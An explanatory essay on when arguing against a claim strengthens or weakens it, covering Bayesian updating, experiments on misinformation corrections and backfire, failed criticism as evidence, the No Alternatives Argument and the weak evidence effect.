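# Does Arguing Against a Claim Strengthen or Weaken It?

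## What it means to strengthen or weaken a claim

People who argue against a claim usually want others to believe it less, and they usually succeed. Sometimes, though, their argument strengthens the claim, and in some of those cases it should. Philosophers study how arguments should affect belief, while psychologists and political scientists test experimentally how they do, often using false news stories or medical myths. Comparing this work takes some care because "stronger" can mean several things, and a single reply can strengthen a claim in one sense while weakening it in another.

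Suppose a town opens a new bridge, and a resident writes to the local newspaper that it is unsafe. He says the deck hums in a high wind, so something must have come loose. The town's engineer replies that the hum comes from the handrails, which carry no load, and that an inspection has found no cracks in the deck. The disputed claim is that the bridge is unsafe, and her answer bears on it in four ways.

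### Support, credence, certainty and reach

Strengthening or weakening a claim can mean changing how well the evidence supports it. This support doesn't depend on anyone noticing it. Confirmation theory is the branch of philosophy that studies it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) describes the field as an attempt to model reasoning that falls short of proof. Evidence can support a claim and still leave it improbable. Maher (2005) points out that seeing one thing of a kind with some property does not, in general, make it probable that everything of that kind has it. One lorry crossing a bridge safely is some evidence that all lorries will, but it is not enough to justify opening the bridge to traffic.

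Readers also have a credence in the claim, which is how probable they think it is, from 0 to 100%. Credence can differ from support. Someone who never opens the newspaper keeps her old credence even though the evidence has changed, and someone who dislikes the engineer may raise his credence for no good reason.

Attitude certainty is how sure people are of their opinion. Two residents can oppose the bridge equally strongly, while one admits she might think differently tomorrow and the other cannot imagine changing their mind. Rucker (2014) treats certainty as separate from how extreme an attitude is, and counts it among the things that help an attitude last, resist change and guide what people do. A survey that asked residents only for their opinion of the bridge would miss a rise in certainty.

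Finally, a claim has reach, which is how many people have heard it and think it worth discussing. ICAR's *Paradoxes of argumentation*, a dictionary entry from a French research laboratory, quotes the French historian Pierre Vidal-Naquet on one case. *Le Monde* printed an article by Robert Faurisson, who denied that the Nazis had used gas chambers. A refutation followed immediately, but Vidal-Naquet wrote that the question still "ceased to be marginal". The case shows that a refuted claim can still gain an audience, though we can't separate the effect of the refutation from the effect of a leading newspaper printing the article.

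The engineer's letter could easily have all of these effects at once. The evidence that the bridge is unsafe turns out to be weaker than it looked, and most readers become less confident in the claim. The resident, who expected a stronger rebuttal from an official, becomes surer that he is right. Several thousand subscribers who had been driving across without a thought learn that somebody disputes the bridge's safety. Whether the letter "strengthened" the claim depends on which effect is measured, so two researchers who measured different effects could report opposite results without either being wrong.

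### Arguments, refutations and corrections

A claim is a statement whose truth is in dispute. An argument is a claim together with reasons for it. For example, "the bridge is unsafe" is a claim, and the resident's letter about the humming deck is an argument. A counterargument is a reason offered against a claim or against an argument for it.

There are several ways to argue against a claim. The engineer could deny the resident's premise (the bridge does not hum), break the link between the premise and the conclusion (it hums, but because of the handrails), or attack the conclusion directly (an inspection found no cracks). She could also argue for something incompatible with what her opponent wants. ICAR gives the example of two people choosing a site for a school, where one wants the cheaper land and the other wants a shorter journey for the students. Any good reason for the second person's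 site counts against the cheaper one, even though the second person never mentions the price of land.

Breaking the link between a reason and a claim removes that support for the claim but doesn't show that the claim is false. Walton (2009), in *Objections, Rebuttals and Refutations*, explains this with an example from the philosopher John Pollock. An object looks red, and then the observer learns that a red lamp is shining on it. The observer loses the reason for thinking the object is red but gains no reason for thinking it is another colour, since red things also look red under red light. Similarly, if the hum comes from the handrails, the resident has lost his argument, but the bridge might still be unsafe for a reason nobody has raised.

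Newspapers often write that a minister "refuted" an accusation when the minister only denied it. In the stricter usage that Walton recommends, a refutation is a counterargument that succeeds, so the other side has to give up the argument. A correction, by contrast, is a message telling people that something is false, with or without reasons. Some experiments only put the word "FALSE" beside a statement. Others give a reason, for instance that the British spread Marmite contains no meat because it is made from yeast extract.

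A strong argument is also different from a persuasive one. An argument is strong if its reasons, once accepted, give good support to the conclusion, and persuasive if it moves people. A photograph of a collapsed bridge in another country may persuade the whole town, although it has almost no bearing on this bridge, while a table of load calculations may be a strong argument but persuade nobody because nobody reads it. Arguers have a motive to blur the difference. *Dissociation* (2006), a conference paper on techniques of argument, starts from van Eemeren and Houtlosser's earlier view that people in a discussion want to settle their disagreement both reasonably and in their own favour.

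Rational literacy here means the ability to judge how well reasons support a conclusion. Someone with a lot of it would not be swayed by the photograph and would at least ask to see the table. Measuring this ability requires a standard for good support, and scholars of argument do not all use the same one.

### How far belief should move

Probability theory gives an exact account of how a piece of evidence should change a credence. Skillful Reasoning's *Measuring the Strength of Evidence*, part of an online guide to reasoning, states the basic idea: evidence favours whichever hypothesis makes that evidence more likely, and a person's credences should shift accordingly. The size of the shift depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, in what mathematicians call its odds form, then says:

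odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader has a credence of 40% that the bridge is unsafe after reading the resident's letter, and an inspection would find no cracks 90% of the time on a safe bridge and 45% of the time on an unsafe one, because many faults do not show as cracks. Her odds that the bridge is unsafe are 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. She then learns that an inspection found no cracks. The likelihood ratio is 45 to 90, or 1 to 2. Multiplying her odds by a half gives 1 to 3, which is a credence of 25%.

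The handrail explanation works differently. Suppose the same reader put the probability that the bridge was unsafe at 25% before she read the resident's letter, then raised it to 40% because she thought a hum was twice as probable on an unsafe bridge. If the handrails would hum either way, the hum has a likelihood ratio of 1 to 1, and she should go back to 25%, but no lower. Her odds fall to 1 to 6, or about 14%, only when she also takes the inspection into account. (This assumes that the hum and the inspection have no connection apart from the safety of the bridge.) Even a perfect refutation of an argument removes only the support that the argument had added, so lowering the probability further requires a different kind of evidence.

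Bayes' rule does not determine the starting probability. A neighbour who began 80% confident that the bridge was unsafe, and who agrees with the reader about how strong the inspection is as evidence, should end at about 67%. He still thinks the bridge is probably unsafe and the reader still thinks it probably isn't, though both have taken the evidence into account.

A claim can become less likely to be true while becoming more likely relative to a rival explanation. Skillful Reasoning's *Probabilistic Models of Evidence* notes that evidence may favour one hypothesis over another even while credence in both goes down. Suppose bad foundations sometimes crack a deck, but a weak deck cracks much more often. An inspection that finds no cracks then counts a little against bad foundations and a good deal more against a weak deck. It weakens a resident's claim that the foundations are bad relative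 to the engineer's denial, but strengthens it relative to the neighbour's claim that the deck is weak.

Under this rule, a counterargument should raise credence in a claim when people would be more likely to encounter it if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose an engineer has the inspection report but publishes only a complaint about the resident's manners. This gives the town some evidence for the resident's claim, because the engineer would probably have published the report if it refuted the claim.

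### Stronger than what?

Bayes' rule is about how belief should change. To find out how it does change, researchers have to measure belief after a counterargument or correction and compare it with a baseline. Three baselines are common: what the same people believed earlier, what people who heard only the claim believe, and what people who heard neither the claim nor the response believe. The choice of baseline can determine whether a correction appears to work.

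Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, ran an experiment that shows two of these baselines side by side. They chose obscure claims that few people would have met before, half of them true and half false. Some participants read the claims, some read the claims and later a correction or confirmation of each, some read only the corrections and confirmations, and some read nothing. A correction repeated the false claim with the word "FALSE" and a red cross. A week later everyone rated how far they agreed with statements that would make sense if the claims were true. For the false claims, the averages on a scale from 0 to 10 came out like this:

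| What people had read | Agreement a week later |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.01 |
| The claim only | 5.51 |
| The claim, then the correction | 4.98 |
| The correction only | 4.99 |

The correction lowered belief in the claim by about half a point compared with people who had read only the claim, but made no difference compared with people who had read nothing. Both comparisons are valid, but they suit different decisions. The first matters to a fact-checker whose readers have already seen the false story. An editor deciding whether to mention an obscure rumour at all should look at the second.

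The comparison does not always give such a clear answer. Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, studied the notices that tell participants at the end of a study that they have read something false. People who read misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines were 14.3 percentage points more hesitant about vaccination than people who read unrelated material. Those who also got the standard notice were 8.4 points more hesitant. The notice may have helped, but the difference of 5.9 points was not statistically significant, and its readers still ended up more hesitant than if they had never taken part.

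Comparing people with their own earlier answers can mislead, even though it seems more direct. A person who gives an unusually low rating one day will tend to give a more ordinary one three weeks later, whatever happens in between, which statisticians call regression to the mean. If a correction came in between, the rise can look like its effect. In *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate 21 false statements twice, three weeks apart, and corrected the statements for only one group. On the average statement in their first experiment, 12.65% of the corrected people raised their belief by at least two points on an 11-point scale, compared with 24.03% of the people who got no correction. Without that comparison, the correction could appear to have backfired for about one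 person in eight. The first experiment did not assign people to the two groups at random, but a second one did and found the same pattern.

Comparing separate groups can also mislead, because small groups can differ by chance before any correction. In *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) therefore recommend randomly assigning people to receive a correction or not, and measuring everyone's belief before and after. They found only one study that had used this design to test for the backfire effect, where a correction leaves people believing a false claim more strongly than they would have without it.

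To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often report a standardised effect size called d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. On the rough scale in *Quantifying effects and designing studies* (Poldrack, 2020), a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. In the 2022 experiments, rating the false statements a second time without a correction raised belief by a d of a little over 0.2, while corrected people ended up about 1.2 below the uncorrected group's first ratings.

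A large d shows that people's beliefs moved a lot, not that they moved as far as they should have or for good reasons. Ecker and colleagues also tested some participants almost immediately after the corrections. Those who had read only the corrections averaged 3.65 on the false claims, against 4.99 for the people tested after a week. Nothing had happened during the week to make the claims more probable, so under Bayes' rule the ratings should have been the same. Most likely people had forgotten the red crosses. How far a bare "FALSE" from an unfamiliar fact-checking account should have moved them in the first place depends on how often such accounts are right.

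## Whether failed criticism is evidence for a claim

If able people attack a claim for years and find nothing wrong with it, the claim looks more trustworthy, even to readers who cannot follow the debate. How much more they should trust it depends on how likely the critics would have been to fail if the claim were false.

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains a classic version of the idea. Mill saw a great difference between presuming an opinion true because, "with every opportunity for contesting it, it has not been refuted", and presuming it true in order to forbid anyone to refute it. He thought people could not have been as sure of Newton's physics as they were if the law had forbidden them to question it. Mill was answering people who thought a government could ban attacks on an opinion it was sure of, just as it levies taxes and makes war on the strength of its opinions.

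Mill wrote that even after an attack on a claim fails, "we are far enough from certainty still". Newton's physics supports his point. It had survived well over a century of criticism when Mill wrote, but within sixty years Einstein's general relativity had replaced it as the best theory of gravity. Engineers still use Newton's physics to design bridges because it is accurate at low speeds. The failed attacks were good evidence that the theory worked in the cases critics could check, but much weaker evidence that it was true everywhere.

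Some people put more weight on failed criticism than Mill did, particularly where no experiment will settle the question soon. They reason that one reader may miss a flaw in an argument, but a crowd of knowledgeable opponents probably would not. In 2013 one defender of this view applied it to the argument that advanced AI is dangerous. He attributed 30% of its strength to the argument itself and 70% to the failure of the counterarguments. He would have put the second figure higher if the most prominent AI researchers had seriously tried to refute the argument.

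The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Able people tried to find something wrong with the case for a claim.
2. They were more likely to succeed if the claim was false than if it was true.
3. They failed.
4. So the claim is more probable than it was before they tried.

The conclusion follows from the premises by Bayes' rule, so anyone who rejects it in a particular case has to reject a premise. Someone can also accept the whole argument but think the increase in the claim's probability is too small to matter.

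### How much one failure is worth

Suppose the engineer publishes the calculations behind her claim that the bridge is safe, and a rival firm looks for a serious mistake in them. A reader begins with a credence of 50% that the bridge is safe. She thinks the firm has a 60% chance of finding a mistake if the bridge is unsafe and a 20% chance if it is safe, since a sound bridge can have faulty paperwork. Before the firm reports, she can work out what each result would do:

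| Result | How probable she thinks it is | Her credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The firm finds a serious mistake | 40% | 25% |
| The firm finds none | 60% | 67% |

The firm is twice as likely to fail if the bridge is safe (80% versus 40%), so a failure doubles her odds that the bridge is safe, from 1:1 to 2:1. It is three times as likely to succeed if the bridge is unsafe, so a success cuts her odds to 1:3. If she multiplies each possible credence by the probability of reaching it and adds the results, she gets 50%, her starting credence.

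That would happen whatever numbers she chose. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) gives the general rule, in which H is the claim and E is, in this case, a successful critique:

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

The left side is her credence now, and the right side is the average of the credences she might have after the firm reports. If she expected the report to make her surer on average, she would already have a reason to be surer today.

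Anyone who counts failed criticism in favour of a claim must therefore count successful criticism against it. Yudkowsky illustrates how people break this rule with an account by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers treated a bad life as proof of a woman's guilt, but they treated a good life the same way, on the grounds that witches take care to seem virtuous. A believer makes the same mistake by taking weak objections as a sign that the claim is sound and strong ones as a sign that its opponents are desperate.

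The rule also applies to people who are already confident. A reader who was 90% sure of the bridge would go up to about 95% if the firm failed and down to 75% if it succeeded. She can invite critics to test her belief, but she can't expect their criticism to make her more confident on average.

### Five critics, or one critic five times

If five firms independently look for mistakes and find none, the first reader's odds double five times and reach 32 to 1, a credence of 97%. If one firm looks and four others repeat its point, her odds rise to only a little more than 2 to 1, because she could have predicted the other four reports from the first. Real critics usually fall between these two cases. They trained in the same places and read the same papers, so they tend to overlook the same things.

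The number of failed objections to a claim is a poor measure of the evidence for it. If a hundred experts raise the same mistaken objection, they may have copied it from one another, in which case the repetition adds almost no evidence. If each of them searched hard and found nothing better, the claim has survived a hundred searches. They may also have each stopped at the most obvious objection, in which case they could have missed a subtler flaw. A reader would have to know how the experts worked to tell these cases apart.

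The 70% figure for the AI argument assumes that many criticisms failed independently. One way to measure strength is to count how many times the odds double. If the argument alone doubles them three times, for a ratio of 8 to 1, failed criticism would have to double them seven more times, for a further 128 to 1, to account for seven of the ten doublings. That would take seven independent failures, each as informative as the rival firm's.

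### Whether the critics could have found a flaw

Able critics miss many errors. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about academic publishing, describes an experiment in which researchers inserted nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. The reviewers found about three of the nine errors on average, and only 2.58 for one paper. The papers reported randomised controlled trials, and *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* cites the result as a sign that reviewers are not usually good at spotting flaws in such trials.

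Suppose a paper has at most one major error, a reviewer has a 70% chance of missing it, and reviewers never report errors that aren't there. A clean review then favors the paper being sound by about 1.4 to 1, which would raise a reader's confidence from 50% to 59%. Five independent clean reviews favor it by about 6 to 1, well below 32 to 1. Even 6 to 1 may be too high, because some errors are harder to see than others. If nearly every reviewer would miss this one, each of the five clean reviews adds very little evidence.

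For failed criticism to support a claim, the critics must also have seriously tried to refute it. An expert who dismisses an argument with their first thought has hardly tested it, and a million incoherent objections generated by a computer would not make creationism any more credible. Mill should have distinguished claims that nobody has tried to refute from claims that people have tried and failed to refute. Experts ignore many false claims because refuting them isn't worth the time. Their silence is about as likely whether such a claim is true or false, so it is barely evidence.

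Whether critics try to refute a claim depends partly on what they stand to gain. Dellsén argues similarly in *Realism and the absence of rivals* that when a scientific theory has no known competitors, how likely it is that an equally good rival exists depends heavily on social and historical facts, such as how scientific communities are organised. A theory deserves more credit for surviving in a field where young researchers make their names by overturning accepted results than in one where they lose their jobs for trying.

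### Who decides that the critics failed

Often the believer decides whether a criticism has failed. When people discussed the AI example, one objector pointed out that creationists also find the arguments against them unconvincing. By this reasoning, a creationist should become more confident each time a biologist argues with him. A defender can answer that creationists reason badly about this subject and have little to say when biologists reply. That may well be right, but people who reason badly about a subject seldom notice, and a creationist can make the same charge against biologists.

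Bayes' rule still works here if the believer updates only on the fact that she judged the criticism a failure. Suppose she would reach that verdict 95% of the time if the claim were true and 90% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 95 to 90, so a credence of 50% should rise to a little over 51%. Myside bias, the habit of judging arguments in a way that favours what one already believes, brings the 95% and 90% figures closer together.

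Mill saw part of this problem when he asked how anyone can know that an answer is satisfactory if the objectors have no chance to show that it isn't. He also wanted people to hear objections from those who believe them, not only from teachers who present them together with refutations. Another check is to show the claim, the objection and the reply to people with no stake in the matter, and ask them whether the objection worked, regardless of what they think of the claim.

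The judge also has to check whether the argument that survived is the one the critics attacked. If its defenders changed a premise after every objection, the critics were succeeding. Repeated changes like these are evidence that something is wrong with the argument.

### Who is left to judge

Even fair-minded judges can mislead if they are the people the argument happened to persuade. Suppose a thousand people start reading an argument with five steps, and at each step 30% of the remaining readers are unconvinced and leave, whether or not the step is sound. About 170 reach the end, all of them convinced. Someone who consults only people who finished the argument will hear no dissent. If she asks about one of the 830 who left, she will learn that he stopped at a step most readers accepted, so his objection will look like a personal mistake.

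All of this would be at least as likely if the conclusion were false. The believers can be honest and still draw the wrong lesson from the lack of informed opposition. It would be more useful to know how many randomly chosen readers are convinced after reading the whole argument.

Off-putting material near the beginning makes the problem worse. A swindler can benefit from opening with an absurd story, because people who would later see through the fraud stop reading at once. A movement with an outlandish early doctrine or a rude leader can unintentionally lose its best critics in the same way, leaving nobody to refute the rest of its teachings.

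### Old support counted again

People can also grow more confident after hearing objections that didn't fail. In *One Argument Against An Army* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a country called Freedonia whose citizens suspect their neighbour, Sylvania, of causing a series of meteor strikes. They suspect Sylvania because the meteors fell near its border, its stock market behaved oddly beforehand, and its ambassador muttered about "heavenly vengeance". When someone objects that Sylvania does billions of dinars' worth of trade with Freedonia, a believer recites these three reasons, finds that they outweigh the objection, and feels more confident. When someone else points out that Sylvania has no space programme, he recites them again and feels more confident still.

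For example, suppose the believer began at even odds and each of his three reasons doubled them, putting him at 8 to 1, or 89%, before anyone objected. If each objection is evidence of 2 to 1 against Sylvania's guilt, the first should lower his odds to 4 to 1 and the second to 2 to 1, or 67%. But if he recites his reasons after each objection and multiplies his odds by 8 again each time, they rise to 32 to 1 and then to 128 to 1, or more than 99%, because he has counted the same three reasons three times and each objection only once.

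His mistake is easy to confuse with the legitimate argument from failed criticism, since in both cases someone objects and the claim remains credible afterwards. But here nobody showed a flaw in the points about trade and the space programme. The older evidence merely outweighed them. An outweighed objection should still lower credence, unless it was so much weaker than the believer had expected that its weakness is evidence for the claim.

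### When nobody can find an alternative

The philosophers of science Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) analyze a similar argument more formally in *The No Alternatives Argument*. They ask whether a theory gains support when scientists look hard for a rival that fits the same data and don't find one. Particle physicists reasoned this way about the Higgs mechanism, which explains how particles get their mass. From the 1980s they saw no workable alternative, and they strongly expected the Large Hadron Collider to confirm the mechanism, although they had no particular faith in any one detailed version of it. Physicists found a Higgs particle at the collider in 2012.

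A theory does not itself predict that scientists will fail to find a rival to it, so Dawid and colleagues connect that failure to the theory through the unknown number of rivals that exist. They assume that additional rivals never make the search more likely to fail, or make it more likely that scientists have already found a theory that fits all past and future observations. They also assume that the difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of rivals, and that once this number is known, the failure to find a rival provides no further evidence about the theory.

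For any two possible numbers of rivals, i and k, let y be the probability that there are exactly that many, t the probability that the theory is adequate if there are, and f the probability that the search fails if there are. Averaged over how difficult the problem might be, the central step of the proof comes to this:

P(adequate and search fails) − P(adequate) × P(search fails) = sum over all pairs of y_i × y_k × (t_i − t_k) × (f_i − f_k)

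Fewer rivals make the theory more likely to be adequate and the search more likely to fail, so the two differences never have opposite signs and no term is negative. If at least one term is positive, the failed search raises the probability that the theory is adequate. This holds even for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many rivals, as long as she is not certain that there are.

The proof doesn't establish how large the rise is. Suppose there are either no rivals or four, with equal probability, and the theory is 90% likely to be adequate in the first case and 20% in the second. Its overall probability of being adequate is then 55%. If scientists would miss all four rivals 40% of the time, a failed search raises that probability to 70%. If the problem is so hard that they would miss them 95% of the time, it rises only to 56%. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search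 may be stronger evidence that the problem is too hard for current science than that the theory is right.

Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, extend the proof from missing theories to missing arguments, a case very close to failed criticism. If someone has searched for good arguments for a claim and found none, the claim becomes less probable. By the same proof, a search that finds no good arguments against a claim makes it more probable, even though textbooks usually list this "argument from ignorance" as a fallacy. Eva and Hartmann add that a person who has found no good argument on either side can't count only one of the two absences, or she could "support" whichever answer she liked. So a believer who cites the critics' failure should also say how the search for positive evidence has gone.

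In *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2018), Menon rejects the analogy between missing theories and missing arguments. He also objects to the original argument, saying that the formal result cannot guarantee more than negligible support. In *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* (2021), Dawid replies that the starting probabilities needed for a significant effect are plausible in a research field with a record of success. He had already conceded part of the point in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017), arguing that a lack of alternatives can be shown to have a significant effect only when combined with other evidence, and that no field of science has yet produced a conclusive case of this kind.

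The most useful additional evidence would be a track record. If theories that lacked rivals in some field have usually gone on to pass their tests, the next such theory deserves more trust. Oriti's *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) warns that the historical work needed to establish this record properly is extremely difficult. Oriti also observes that cautious scientists seldom say a lack of alternatives makes a theory more likely to be true, and tend to say only that it is the best one available.

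Outside science, the record may not exist. Dawid and colleagues point out that philosophical theories have no history of being tested, so nobody can use test results to work out how much support such a theory gains from a lack of alternatives. The 70% credited to failed criticism of the AI argument had the same weakness. To justify it, someone would have needed to know how often similar arguments withstand similar critics and still turn out to be wrong.

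## How a weak case can count against the side that makes it

A criticism can be correct and still help the claim it attacks. Suppose a campaigner wants the town's bridge closed. He spends a year going through the inspection files, then writes to the newspaper that the bridge is unsafe because its lane markings have faded. He is right about the markings, and faded markings do make a bridge slightly more dangerous. But a reader may think that someone so determined would have mentioned cracked steel if he had found any, and so become more confident that the bridge is safe.

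With suitable numbers, her reaction is reasonable. Suppose faded markings are 1.1 times as probable on an unsafe bridge as on a safe one, and a year's search of the files would turn up nothing worse 90% of the time if the bridge is safe but only 30% of the time if it is unsafe. The markings multiply her odds that the bridge is unsafe by 1.1, and finding nothing worse multiplies them by a third. If she started at 40%, she ends at about 20%.

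A weak argument for a conclusion can lower belief in that conclusion, which psychologists call the weak evidence effect. The campaigner argued that the bridge is unsafe, so the effect can raise belief in the claim he attacked. Several research groups have produced the effect in experiments, but they disagree about whether the people who show it are reasoning like this reader or making a mistake.

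### What a referee leaves out

If a maths teacher recommends a pupil for a mathematics degree by writing only that he is punctual and polite, the university will probably think less of him. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, asked how this could be rational. Punctuality is a good quality, and under Bayes' rule a fact that is more probable if a hypothesis is true than if it is false can only raise the hypothesis's probability. They answer that the teacher's failure to mention maths is a second piece of evidence.

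They compare this to reading a railway timetable. A traveller who doesn't find Oxford among the stops concludes that the train won't stop there, because a timetable lists every stop. She could conclude much less from a friend who happened to mention a few of the stations. So Harris and colleagues allow for three kinds of evidence about a hypothesis h, here that the pupil, James, is a good mathematician. The teacher can assert it (e), deny it (¬e) or not mention it (n). The probability that h is false, given no mention, is then:

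P(¬h given n) = P(¬h) × P(n given ¬h) / P(n)

The probabilities of the three possibilities add up to 1, so the probability of no mention if James is a poor mathematician is P(n given ¬h) = 1 − P(e given ¬h) − P(¬e given ¬h). Silence counts against James whenever P(n given h) is smaller than P(n given ¬h), that is, whenever the teacher is more likely to say nothing about a poor mathematician than about a good one.

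For example, suppose the university is 60% confident that James is good at maths, and his teacher would leave out his maths 15% of the time if he were good at it and 70% of the time if he were not. The teacher's silence should lower the university's confidence to about 24%. A tutor who barely knows James might leave out his maths 90% of the time if he were good at it and 95% of the time if he were not, so her silence should lower it only to about 59%. The politeness adds a little in both cases.

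The formula also covers hostile sources. Suppose a rival for the same university place wrote about James and could only complain about his handwriting. The university should think better of James's maths, because a rival would be more likely to leave maths out if James were good at it. The campaigner's letter helped the case for the bridge for the same reason. In each case the reader makes an argument from ignorance, the supposed fallacy that Eva and Hartmann defended. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013), in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, call the argument implicit because nobody states it.

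To test the account, Harris and colleagues gave 95 students at Cardiff University an invented application from James to study mathematics at Newcastle University. The students rated, from 0 to 100, whether the university should accept him, then read a reference and rated him again. One group read a reference from a teacher who had taught James maths throughout his last two years at school, which said that he "was punctual, and always did his best to look smart". A second group read the same remark from a tutor who met him once a term. A third group read strong praise from the maths teacher, who described James as quick to learn and able to criticise other people's proofs, and then the remark about punctuality.

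The teacher's weak remark lowered the students' ratings when it stood alone and raised them when it followed the strong praise. The tutor's remark had no reliable effect. The rise after strong praise is hard to explain if people average the good things they hear, because the ratings in that group were already at 77.5 and the remark about punctuality should have lowered them. The rise makes sense if the students were listening for what the teacher left out, because the strong praise had already covered everything important. Some students gave such omissions as their reason. One wrote, "He left out lots of information about his ability."

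The evidence for a contrast between the teacher and the tutor is weaker. When Harris and colleagues compared the two groups directly, the difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, which checks only for a difference in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test would have given a p-value of about 0.07, slightly above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

They also asked the students how likely the writer would be to praise James's maths, criticise it or leave it out if he was good at it, and how likely if he was not. Of the 62 students who had read only the weak remark and answered these questions, all but four thought the writer more likely to leave out James's maths if he was bad at it. None of those four showed the effect, which is what the formula predicts, but four people are too few to prove much. The ratings that the formula predicted from each student's probabilities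 had a correlation of 0.43 with the students' actual ratings, which is respectable for a formula with no adjustable parameters but leaves more than four-fifths of the variation unexplained.

### How many arguments the speaker could choose from

How much a listener should conclude from a speaker's silence depends on how many arguments the speaker had. *Biased information as anti-information*, an essay by the writer Gwern, includes a calculation by a correspondent called nshepperd that quantifies this. Suppose every argument for a conclusion has a numerical quality. The qualities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a mean of 1.05 if the conclusion is true, or 0.95 if it is false. A speaker who has n arguments presents the best four, and their qualities are 1.10, 1.09, 1.08 and 1.07.

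All four are better than the average argument for a true conclusion. Each of them is more probable if the conclusion is true, and together they favour it by 2.34 to 1. But the listener also knows that every argument the speaker held back is worse than 1.07. An argument has a 54% chance of being that bad if the conclusion is true and a 73% chance if it is false. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.744, and the listener has to multiply by this once for each argument that the speaker held back:

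likelihood ratio = 2.34 × 0.744^(n − 4)

| Arguments the speaker had | Likelihood ratio | Credence of a listener who began at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.34 | 70% |
| 6 | 1.29 | 56% |
| 7 | 0.96 | 49% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 28% |
| 20 | 0.02 | 2% |

The speaker presents the same four arguments in every row. If the speaker had only six to choose from, the best four could easily be this modest even if the conclusion were true. With ten to choose from, a speaker defending a true conclusion should have found something much better, since the best of the ten would average about 1.36. The four arguments are as strong as before, but the listener now knows that the other six were all weaker than 1.07.

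Listeners rarely know how many arguments a speaker had. A listener who initially thinks six and ten are equally likely, whether or not the conclusion is true, should use a ratio of about 0.58. This is closer to the figure for ten than the one for six, partly because a speaker with ten arguments is more likely to have four as good as these.

A mediocre case against a claim can make the claim more believable when it comes from a well-prepared critic than when it comes from an amateur. A listener who knows that a law firm has spent two years attacking a patent should expect excellent arguments if the patent is invalid, so arguments that are only good may not make the listener doubt the patent.

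### Disputes with two sides

Courts are a natural place to test this because everyone knows that each side picks its own evidence. *When negative evidence increases confidence* (McKenzie, Lee and Chen, 2002) reports four experiments in which people heard both sides of a dispute. A case that other people had judged to be weak support for one side often made listeners more confident in the opposing side. This was more likely when the opposing side had spoken first and made a strong case.

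McKenzie and colleagues explain the result by proposing that listeners compare a case with the strength they think it should have, and that a case below that standard pushes them the other way. The standard is high because listeners expect each side to present a biased selection of the evidence. When it was clear that a weak case was unbiased, it moved people in the direction it supported. This suggests that listeners were responding to the way a partisan chooses evidence, not simply to the weakness of the evidence.

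The standard also rises after a strong opening case. A Bayesian could explain this without a threshold. Suppose a prosecutor shows that the defendant's fingerprints were on the safe. An innocent defendant would probably have an explanation, such as having worked in the building. If his lawyer replies only that he is kind to his neighbours, the jury can infer that he has no explanation. The same remark would have done little harm if the prosecutor had produced nothing. Harris and colleagues prefer an account of this kind to McKenzie's because they think Bayes' rule explains the effect without a separate standard.

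With forensic evidence, whether a weak case counts against the side that makes it may depend on how the expert expresses the strength of the evidence. In *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013) ran two experiments, with 494 and 411 people, who read a summary of a theft trial that included an expert's testimony. The expert gave the strength of the evidence either as a likelihood ratio or in words. According to NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, people thought the defendant slightly more likely to be guilty when the expert gave a ratio of 4.5, but less likely to be guilty than before when the expert called the same evidence "weak or limited" support for guilt.

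A ratio of 4.5 should raise a juror's confidence in his guilt from 50% to about 82%, so people who became less sure made a large error if they understood the evidence as the expert meant it. But they may have understood it differently, because "weak or limited" suggests that the evidence fell short, whereas 4.5 means little to someone who doesn't know that forensic ratios can reach the hundreds of thousands. Jurors given the words could therefore have concluded that the prosecution's evidence was worse than they had expected. Martire and colleagues think their results fit an explanation based on expectations. The effect appeared for evidence of guilt but not for evidence of innocence, perhaps because jurors expect more from a prosecutor, who has to prove the case.

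*What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) also lists a later study by Martire's group. In that study, a ratio of 5.5 caused no reversal, but the words "weak or limited" did, as did a cross placed just to the right of the middle of an unnumbered line. The cross contains no discouraging words, but like them it shows readers how far the evidence falls below the strongest possible.

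### The case for a mistake

The psychologists Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman named the weak evidence effect in work that Brown University (2011) announced as a finding about defective reasoning. *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, an online discussion of the work, reproduces one of their questions, in which participants estimated how likely hybrid and electric cars were to make up at least a fifth of the American fleet by 2025. Some participants first read that the Senate had passed a bill giving buyers a $250 tax credit. They gave lower estimates than those who hadn't read about the credit, although a separate group judged the credit to be evidence that more people would buy the cars.

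Fernbach's explanation is that people concentrate on the cause they have just been told about and forget the others. Someone asked about electric cars with no further information might think of petrol prices, better batteries and worries about the climate. Someone who has just read about a $250 credit thinks mainly about whether $250 would persuade anyone to buy a car, decides that it wouldn't, and gives a low answer. Fernbach told ABC News (2011) that people "focus too much on that piece of positive evidence". ABC also reported that all five experiments called for quick, intuitive judgments. In the radio talk *Weak Evidence*, Fernbach (2011) presented the effect as a drawback of a style of thinking that usually serves people well.

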